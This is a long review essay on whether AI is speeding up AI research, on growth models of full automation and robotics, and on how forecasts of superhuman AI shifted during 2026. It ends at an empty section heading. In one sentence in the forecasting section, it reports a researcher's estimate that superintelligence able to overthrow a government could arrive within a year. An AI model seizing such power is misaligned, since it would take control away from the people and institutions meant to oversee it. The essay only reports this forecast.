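METR's newest design avoids the first problem by giving every participant AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly gave each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

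This experiment compares one AI model with another, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. It also tests only one task, and AI does best on tasks like this one, where the result is easy to measure. Still, random assignment makes the experiment better evidence than a survey for the claim that newer models speed up at least some research work. METR could repeat the method with each new model and with vaguer tasks.

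### Shorter timelines or an explosion?

AI research could be automated quickly without causing an explosion. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) takes METR's assessment as strong evidence of rapid progress towards automation and moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. The case for rapid progress is almost direct, because if AI already speeds up research as much as METR's assessment suggests and is improving faster than expected, full automation of AI research is probably closer than it seemed.

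Davidson divides the feedback loop that could drive an intelligence explosion into three links. One is how much extra research labour a company gets from a more capable model. This link looks much stronger than Davidson had thought, because about two years' worth of ordinary progress on the index seems to have produced a very large increase in labour.

Another question is how much that labour adds to total research effort when compute doesn't keep up. Davidson changes his mind only slightly on this. A doubling of the pace without faster growth in training compute is evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps, but not against a ceiling at several times today's pace, because Anthropic hasn't reached that pace.

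The remaining link is how much progress comes from a given amount of research effort. Davidson thinks this link is also a bit stronger, because METR believes that some of the acceleration in late 2025 had causes other than AI. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has to give more weight to this link, unless Anthropic also hired much faster or gave its researchers many more chips for experiments.

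Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but that "it could still go either way". Lifland and colleagues are less cautious and expect an explosion soon. Davidson's caution seems right, because the assessment measured a loop in which people still do most of the important work and compute is still growing. No one has measured *r* with compute fixed and AI doing all the work. In the first version of the post, Davidson expected automating AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even if *r* is below 1.

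## How fast could a fully automated economy grow?

Faster AI research would improve software first, but the rest of the economy also needs factories, power stations and workers. Economic growth has also been remarkably steady. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarises an essay by the economist Charles Jones, US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, even as electrification, the car and the computer spread. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) defines "explosive growth" as ten times that rate, or about 30% a year, which would double the economy every two to three years.

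Economists disagree widely about how much AI could speed up economic growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years with forecasts of more than 30% growth every year. Much of the gap depends on whether machines take over all the work or only most of it.

### An economy that builds its own workers

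A factory owner who doubles the number of machines without hiring anyone soon has machines standing idle. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that human labour has always complemented machines, so as machines multiply, there are eventually too few people to work with them. If companies could build workers too, they could use some of each year's output to build more workers, who would produce more output the next year.

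Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe the extreme case, where a machine can replace a person at anything:

output = *A* × *K* + *B* × *L*

Here *K* is the number of machines, *L* is the number of people, and *B* is what one person produces. Because output can consist of machines, *A* is the number of machines one machine can build in a year.

Suppose *A* is 0.5, owners reinvest 40% of output, and 5% of machines wear out each year. Once machines do nearly all the work, their number grows by 15% a year (0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05) and doubles every five years, without any new technology. If better designs raise *A* to 1, growth rises to 35% a year and the doubling time falls to 2.3 years. Growth would keep speeding up as long as the machines kept improving.

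Land and minerals would slow this down, because investment can't multiply them. In a version of the model with a fixed resource, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to such inputs. Today these are mainly people, and their share is about 67%, so if technology improves by 1% a year, the economy grows by 1.5%. Under full automation, only natural resources would be left, and if they earned 5% of income, the economy would grow by 20% a year.

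Full automation might not require cheaper robots. Trammell and Korinek show that if a machine that can do all work is available at some price, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. That could take a very long time if the machine costs a thousand times as much as a worker.

### When people still do some of the work

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), also found that full automation could make growth explosive. Their model gives a very different result if people keep even a few essential tasks. Machines do a share *β* of the tasks, and people do the rest. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, and leaving out general technological progress, the model becomes

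output = 1 / (*β*²/*K* + (1 − *β*)²/*L*).

As machines become unlimited, the first term in the brackets disappears, and output can't rise above *L*/(1 − *β*)².

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, half growing food and half caring for patients. If machines produce unlimited food, total output only doubles, because people still need care and the same 50 workers provide it. If the 50 farm workers move into care, output doubles again, to four times its original level, after which more machines add nothing.

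The next table extends the calculation to other shares and to an elasticity of 0.3. It shows the factor by which output can grow if machines can do unlimited amounts of the tasks they take over.

| Share of people's tasks that machines take over | Freed workers stay idle, elasticity 0.3 | Freed workers stay idle, elasticity 0.5 | Freed workers move, elasticity 0.3 | Freed workers move, elasticity 0.5 |
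|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 27 | 100 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 72 | 400 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Even with a permanent bottleneck, the economy could therefore grow very fast for a long time, provided that machines take over nearly everything and displaced workers can do the remaining work. If accountants can't become electricians or nurses, the limit is far lower.

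The limits apply only if the elasticity is below 1, and the history of computing suggests that it is. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, we would expect firms to have spent a growing share of their money on it. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, based on studies of how well capital replaces labour.

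They also calculate what unlimited productivity would add if nothing else changed. Software accounts for about 2% of the economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1% with an elasticity of 0.3 and by about 2% with 0.5. Cognitive work accounts for roughly a third, and unlimited amounts of it would raise output by about 19% with an elasticity of 0.3 and 50% with 0.5. In the essay that Conversable Economist summarises, Jones assumes that AI replaces half of all inputs and also gets 19%, which implies an elasticity of about 0.2.

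These calculations leave out what the office workers would do next. If they all moved into physical jobs and doubled the labour there, the gain with an elasticity of 0.3 would rise from 19% to about 48%. This large one-off gain, spread over 20 years, would add only two percentage points a year to growth.

### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti also ask how much automation contributed to past growth. Productivity in American private business grew by an average of 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, and they split this growth into improvements in machines, improvements in people and everything else. Machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. Improvements in people and everything else together contributed almost nothing to overall productivity growth.

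They then imagine that machines kept improving after 1950 but never took over another task. In that case, at least 87% of the productivity growth disappears. By this account, growth came mostly from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. A better loom helps only with weaving, so if automation stopped, cloth would become plentiful while other goods stayed scarce.

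The figure of 87% depends on a very uncertain measurement. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, which ones machines did. By its answers, machines did about 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation went half as fast, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the calculation no longer shows that automation mattered much. With an elasticity of 0.1, the loss is 57% instead of 87%. Automation was probably a major source of growth, but nobody has measured its contribution well.

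To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation produces new ideas and new ideas produce more automation. In one scenario, machines keep improving at their past average rate, and growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are then 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Whether machines eventually do all tasks or only 97% of them makes no visible difference for 75 years.

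In the other case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry did. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and it reaches 13% in newer simulations that Jones (2026) presented in May in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must fail before then, but it shows growth speeding up sharply once the last human tasks are automated.

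Growth in the slow case is slow largely because of the pace of automation Jones and Tonetti chose. In their data, machines take over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If that rate stayed constant, people would still do about 10% of all tasks in 2060. At the computer industry's rate of 4%, people would do about 4%. Neither case would apply if AI learned nearly all the remaining tasks within ten years.

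Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes this objection and forecasts that robots will match typical workers by about 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. The objection to the model is sound, but the date for robots rests mainly on AI's progress at cognitive tasks, and on the assumption that this progress will carry over to physical ones. The slow progress of self-driving cars is a reason for caution. Jones points out that more than 20 years have passed since DARPA, a US defence research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless cars.

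### Why one model needs only 13% of tasks

The main model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) produces explosive growth with much less automation. In this model, the long-run growth rate doubles if machines take over 8% of the tasks in every sector, including research, and growth becomes explosive at 13%. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the model for a wider audience.

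The model includes two feedback loops. AI research produces better AI, which speeds up further research, and higher output pays for more computers and more research. Automating a task in computer hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because hardware research has historically run into diminishing returns more slowly.

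The main difference from Jones and Tonetti is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The 13% threshold assumes this elasticity is exactly 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), so more of one task can always make up for a shortage of another. This table shows how total output grows if machines do 13% of the tasks and get better at them while everything else stays the same.

| Output of the automated tasks | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
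|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as much | 1.06 times | 1.15 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 million times as much | 1.06 times | 1.15 times | 6 times |
| Unlimited | 1.06 times | 1.15 times | No limit |

With an elasticity of 1, automating the same 13% of tasks can sustain a feedback loop indefinitely. If the elasticity is lower, the gains from those tasks soon run out, and growth can accelerate only if machines keep taking over new ones. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important in the economics of AI, and they show that automation can overcome them if it advances fast enough. The 13% figure is therefore a poor guide to when growth would take off while people still do the other 87% of the work.

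In their most striking simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years. This simulation also leaves out bottlenecks, so the same caution applies. Even in the model without bottlenecks, an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach very fast growth.

### RAND's simulations of tools and agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares two possible economies between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work and do research. In "Agent World", AI can replace people in both, and companies can add AI workers by buying more compute. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs.

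| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average GDP in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

A few simulations with explosive growth raise the Agent World averages. At the median growth rate of 4.6% a year, an economy would be only about 1.7 times as large after 20 years as one growing at 2.0%. In about 2% of the simulations, Agent World grew slightly more slowly than Tool World.

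Growth stays below 30% in most simulations, even though the AI workers can do everything, because companies have to pay for them. Across the simulations, spending on compute ranges from 0.3% to 10% of GDP, and the number of AI workers that a unit of compute can run varies by a factor of 1,000. The number of workers per unit of compute has the largest effect on the results.

Epoch AI has since estimated that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a leading AI agent at once. If the copies never stopped, they would work as many hours as roughly 145 million to 750 million full-time employees. But existing agents can't do most jobs, so this much labour doesn't yet amount to Agent World.

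Sytsma does not present either economy as a forecast. Agent World assumes that AI is safe and that the transition has no major costs, and the model doesn't explicitly limit the supply of energy. It also treats an AI agent as a perfect substitute for any worker, so it leaves out the hard-to-automate human tasks that Jones and Tonetti describe, many of which are physical.

### Robots and the difficulty of using hands

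Robots have improved, but they are still far from general workers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reports that they can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Language models can direct robot arms and fly drones. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. The work that Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep for decades is much harder than folding laundry. Their examples include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

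The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed in the 1980s that tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa. Jones and Tonetti give the usual explanation for this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox. Evolution improved our ancestors' vision, walking and use of their hands over millions of years, so these abilities are very good and feel effortless. It never selected for solving equations, so machines can beat people at that more easily.

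Training data are another obstacle, because nobody had recorded details such as how hard fingers press on a screwdriver. Developers now collect this data by having people operate robots remotely, which is slow.

Binder expects general AI to solve most of these problems. An AI that could do every remote job would have to understand mechanical engineering and animation, so it would know a great deal about how objects move. Crude hands would not prevent it from doing physical work. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with two metal hooks in place of a hand.

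These examples show that a clever operator can do skilled work with simple tools, but not that the work would be fast or cheap. Binder notes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present. Even people who expect rapid progress disagree about what is missing. Binder thinks hardware is not the bottleneck, while Bayesian Investor thinks ordinary hardware engineering is now the main bottleneck.

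Once robots work, they could pay for themselves quickly. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. The payback time depends heavily on the robot's speed. A robot that worked a fifth as fast as a person would do $6 worth of work an hour. If it cost $3 an hour to run, it would save $3 an hour and take 14 months to pay for itself. Many companies would still buy one.

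A few physical tasks could also stay with people for much longer than the rest. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical work to Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI. If an essential physical task could not be automated at any price, people would keep some essential work even with unlimited compute. With limited compute, they would also keep some if the task were just very expensive to automate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that, in the meantime, AI could design factories and direct the people building them.

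### How quickly could industry copy itself?

Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all industrial work and asks how fast industry could then expand. The calculation uses a method that the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. It relies on input-output tables, which are official records of what each industry buys from every other. These tables show, for example, how much electricity and ore an aluminium smelter uses, and how much aluminium goes into an aircraft. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry needs.

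A small industrial economy might have 100 tonnes of machinery that produces 170 tonnes of goods a year. It uses 60 tonnes as materials and fuel and 10 to replace worn-out machines. If the remaining 100 tonnes become new machinery, the economy doubles in a year. A real economy has hundreds of industries, and a shortage in one can hold up the others. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which all of them can grow together.

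Binder applied this method to 402 American industries, using 2017 tables, and found that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. With construction delays included, each doubling would take well under two years. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the result, because they are a small part of total output.

Growth would be this much faster than today's mainly because owners would reinvest more of the output. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, since extra factories would have nobody to run them. If robots could run them, owners could put most of the output into more factories. Even if they reinvested only half, output would double every 20 months.

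The yearly doubling applies to an economy that is already fully automated. Growth would be slower during the transition, because today's factories make few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. In Binder's simulation of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years, then again in another two.

Binder answers the bottleneck argument by saying that freed workers could do whatever robots can't. If people still had to do one task in 20, moving all workers into those tasks would let production grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This limit is lower than the 72-fold and 400-fold limits that the task model gives for 95% automation, because it assumes that no task can substitute for another. But at one doubling a year, production would grow 20-fold in little more than four years, which is not long to retrain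 most of the workforce or automate the last tasks.

The estimate also measures physical output, such as tonnes of steel and numbers of machines, not GDP. Trammell and Korinek show that machines could multiply rapidly while human services still held back growth in consumption. In the earlier example of food and care, unlimited food only doubled total output. Similarly, factories that doubled their output every year could produce 1,000 times as much after ten years, while GDP rose far less because it gives less weight to goods as they get cheaper. Jones's slow growth and Binder's fast growth could therefore both occur in the same economy, but only if people still did a large part of the work.

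### Energy, materials, construction and regulation

Energy would slow the expansion early on and eventually stop it. Binder estimates that cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years to double. Trammell and Korinek note that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. Energy use could double only about 12 times before reaching that amount. If it doubled every two years, growth on Earth would have to stop, or use much less energy, within about 25 years.

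Raw materials look like a smaller problem, since mining is only about 1% of output. If minerals became ten times as expensive to extract, the economy would have to spend about another 9% of its output on them. But if miners couldn't produce more copper at any price, the shortage would hold back everything that needs copper, however little each product contained. New mines often take a decade or more to open. Robots could dig faster, but they would still have to find the ore and wait for permits.

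Delays matter more than they might seem to, because new capacity can't help build anything until it is finished. The table shows how a delay between paying for a factory and using it would slow the growth of an industry that would otherwise double every year.

| Average delay | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 100% |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 56% |
| 2 years | 2 years | 41% |
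| 5 years | 3.1 years | 25% |
| 10 years | 4.6 years | 16% |

An average delay of five years would bring growth below the 30% threshold for explosive growth, but still leave it faster than any large economy has sustained. Robots that worked day and night could shorten construction, but part of the delay comes from planning rules, safety reviews and objections from neighbours, which depend on people.

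Governments could also forbid such an expansion. Binder doubts that a ban would last, because any country that allowed the robots would become much richer and better armed than its rivals within a few years. Military competition makes that argument fairly strong, but it is weaker for small countries acting alone, since advanced chips depend on suppliers in only a few places. Epoch AI estimates that even China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the chip supply as the United States. If the few governments that controlled those suppliers agreed to, they could slow everyone else for some time.

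*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it yet. Binder's calculation strengthens the case that industry could physically grow that fast, but it can't show how soon robots will be able to do the work or how much delay governments and voters will insist on.

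## When do forecasters expect AI to surpass people at everything?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Later that month Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. These forecasts disagree less than the 13-year gap suggests, because they are about different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that "timelines" can refer to the first AI with some ability, its first effects on the physical world, or the point after which human decisions no longer matter.

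Forecasters mainly get their dates by extending a trend until it reaches a threshold, simulating how AI research might speed itself up, surveying experts, or combining the judgments of many forecasters.

### From a trend to a date

A trend gives a date only after someone has decided what to measure and what value counts as arrival. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, try to date the "automated coder". This is AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They assume that the extra speed programmers get from AI (uplift minus one) doubles at a steady rate. The wait is then

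months = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)),

where *u* is uplift today, *U* is the uplift at which the automated coder arrives, and *d* is the doubling time in months. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a threshold of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The first row of the table shows the result, and each of the other rows changes one number.

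| | Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| Higher threshold | 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| Faster doubling | 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| Slower doubling | 2 | 7 months | 20 | February 2029 |
| Lower uplift today | 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| Higher uplift today | 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |

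Raising the threshold by 60% delays the date by less than four months, whereas changing the estimate of current uplift from 1.2 to 4 moves it by 20 months. The lower estimate is the top of the range METR found in a trial with programmers, and the higher is the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April. METR thought its figures were too low, and the staff may well have exaggerated.

The threshold is a bigger problem for forecasts based on time horizons, because nobody knows how long a task AI must finish before it can replace a team of engineers. In the spring, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

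Extrapolation also fails if the trend can't last. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, calculated that Anthropic's revenue would equal the whole world's GDP in early 2028 if it kept growing as it had in early 2026. The AI Futures Project uses revenue in one of its three methods for estimating when the automated coder will arrive, but it assumes revenue will grow more slowly than Anthropic's recent rate of tenfold a year.

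Simulations are meant to include factors that simple trends leave out. The group's main model combines human and AI labour, compute and "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments), and lets better AI speed up the research that improves it. This usually gives earlier dates than simple trends do. Cotra worked out a crude version in November and found that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the current acceleration compounds, though nobody knows yet whether it will.

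### Four forecasts in one year

The AI Futures Project's dates moved earlier with every update in 2026. The first three rows below give median dates, except for November, where they give the year in which all the authors thought the milestone would probably arrive.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
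| August | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April change came mostly from METR's time horizons. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), new models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

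In August the group added two forecasting methods, one based on uplift and the other on revenue. Kokotajlo became more confident because all three methods gave him similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since he chose the inputs for all three. Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagreed widely about how late the automated coder might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance that it would arrive by October 2070.

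November's milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, is more demanding. It is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably happen in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

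The largest cause was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which the group calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group then made several simple extrapolations, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. In the runs of its simulation that matched the 1.7 figure, the median arrival date was February 2027. The date was later when the runs also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because the speed-up then grew more slowly between May and November than in most of the runs that matched 1.7.

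A great deal therefore depends on one partly redacted assessment. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be roughly 1.2, and most of the surprise would disappear. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and acknowledged their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would change their main conclusions. They also assumed, when estimating their dates, that nobody would deliberately slow AI down.

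### How accurate has *AI 2027* been?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by publication, and suggests treating the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed. If superintelligence doesn't arrive in 2027, that alone won't show that the group's probabilities were wrong.

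In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They had expected the best score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified to reach 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By August they had raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90% of what they had predicted.

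An article on Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The group's own estimates put the uplift from AI in AI research at only 17% of the scenario's prediction, and the rest of the scenario depends on that uplift. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction, which is hard to explain if AI is not useful in practice.

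The METR assessment then reversed the grade on uplift. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario, when nine months earlier it had been far behind. Some of this change reflects real progress during 2026, but such a large swing also shows that forecasters don't know how to measure uplift well.

### Other forecasters who changed their minds

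Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown.

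In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. The change is notable because he had spent more than a year arguing that AI's inability to learn on the job would hold it back.

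Mathematics was a large part of the reason. AI solved famous problems even though there was little evidence that it could ask deep questions or open new fields. Patel argues that this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians mostly want to understand, so settling many conjectures gives them only part of what they want, while an AI company wants to know which training method works and seldom needs a theory of why. This is a good reason to expect AI to contribute a lot to AI research. Mathematics is a weaker guide to how fast that research will go, because a program can check a proof with little computation, while testing a training method can take a large number of scarce chips.

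These revisions all came within a few weeks of each other and drew on much of the same evidence, so agreement among several forecasters on 2027 or 2028 is much less informative than agreement among the same number of independent studies would be.

### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

Surveys reach people who don't specialise in forecasting AI, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In their survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. When they asked other respondents about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116. Both questions were about what would be possible, not what employers would adopt. The two dates should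 be close together because occupations consist of tasks, but they are 69 years apart.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI did so in September 2026.

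The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, puts questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with the best records at predicting political events. Many of its questions have a number and a deadline, such as a benchmark score at the end of 2026, so anyone can check the answers. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of its forecasts and others with what happened:

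| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
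| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical error was even larger than his. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

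Combining many forecasts usually works well. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. But superintelligence can arrive at most once, so there is no such record for checking forecasts of its arrival. Averaging also can't correct a mistake that nearly all forecasters share.

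AI models now forecast almost as accurately as superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). But superforecasters predicted AI progress less accurately than AI experts did, so matching them would not make a model reliable at predicting when AI will surpass people at everything.

### Why the wait could be much longer

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the online shop Steam by the end of 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed by then. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how likely an intelligence explosion is with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Erdil considers the evidence for one too weak and puts the chance at 10% to 20% in the next three years, while Kokotajlo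 puts it above 50%.

Erdil's two forecasts are consistent if only an explosion could bring full automation quickly. If there is a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029, and it would lead to full automation by 2040, that contributes 20 percentage points to the 50% chance implied by a 2040 median. The other 30 points must come from the 80% of cases without an early explosion, so the chance of full automation by 2040 in those cases would be about 37%. Full automation also includes physical work, which needs robots as well as better software.

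Some evidence supports Erdil's view. His study of computer chess found returns to software research slightly too low for an explosion, though most later estimates for other kinds of AI are higher. Progress has also depended on inputs that can't keep growing as fast as they have. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow. Wiblin reports that the world's supply of compute has been tripling every year, but the number of machines able to print the most advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year.

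AI research might have a bottleneck that current measures miss. Wiblin points out that software engineering is only part of AI research, and that it takes up less of researchers' time as AI does more of it. AI's progress on long, messy tasks could lag behind its progress on coding by many years. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the August update, thinks the bottleneck might be AI's judgment about what is true and its reliability in doing what people want. If these improve more slowly than technical skill, researchers would have to keep checking AI's work, and uplift would grow more slowly.

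Kokotajlo replies that AI's present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would disappear fairly quickly once AI automated AI research. That answers the objection only if AI can automate the research while it still has those weaknesses. According to Patel's summary of the debate, the two agreed that the gap between their probabilities is not huge, and that even Erdil's figure is high enough to require serious planning.

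### Ability and deployment

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI would take decades to have large effects on the economy and society. They distinguished between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. They focused mainly on what happens after AI gains an ability, when firms have to redesign their work, employees have to learn new roles, and regulators and customers have to trust the results.

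In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework applies "unless and until" something breaks with the past, such as self-improving AI. He takes that possibility seriously but argues that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He also compares AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution, a much larger claim than the word "normal" suggests.

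An AI company could therefore have a superhuman researcher in 2027 while most offices looked much as they do now. Even Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, thinks it is wrong to assume that current AI can automate all office work. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) includes an objection from a reader who uses AI at work every day and says the essay's picture doesn't match that experience. This is strong evidence about today's AI, but little evidence about AI that can learn a job as a new employee does.

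The slow adoption of past technologies is also a less certain guide if AI becomes general. Much of the delay in electrifying factories came from redesigning buildings and training people. AI that could do all cognitive work could plan how to reorganise a workplace, write the software and train the staff, but it would still need permits, equipment and customers willing to rely on it. Deployment might then take years instead of decades, and the time could differ greatly between a software firm and a hospital.

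### What past mistakes imply

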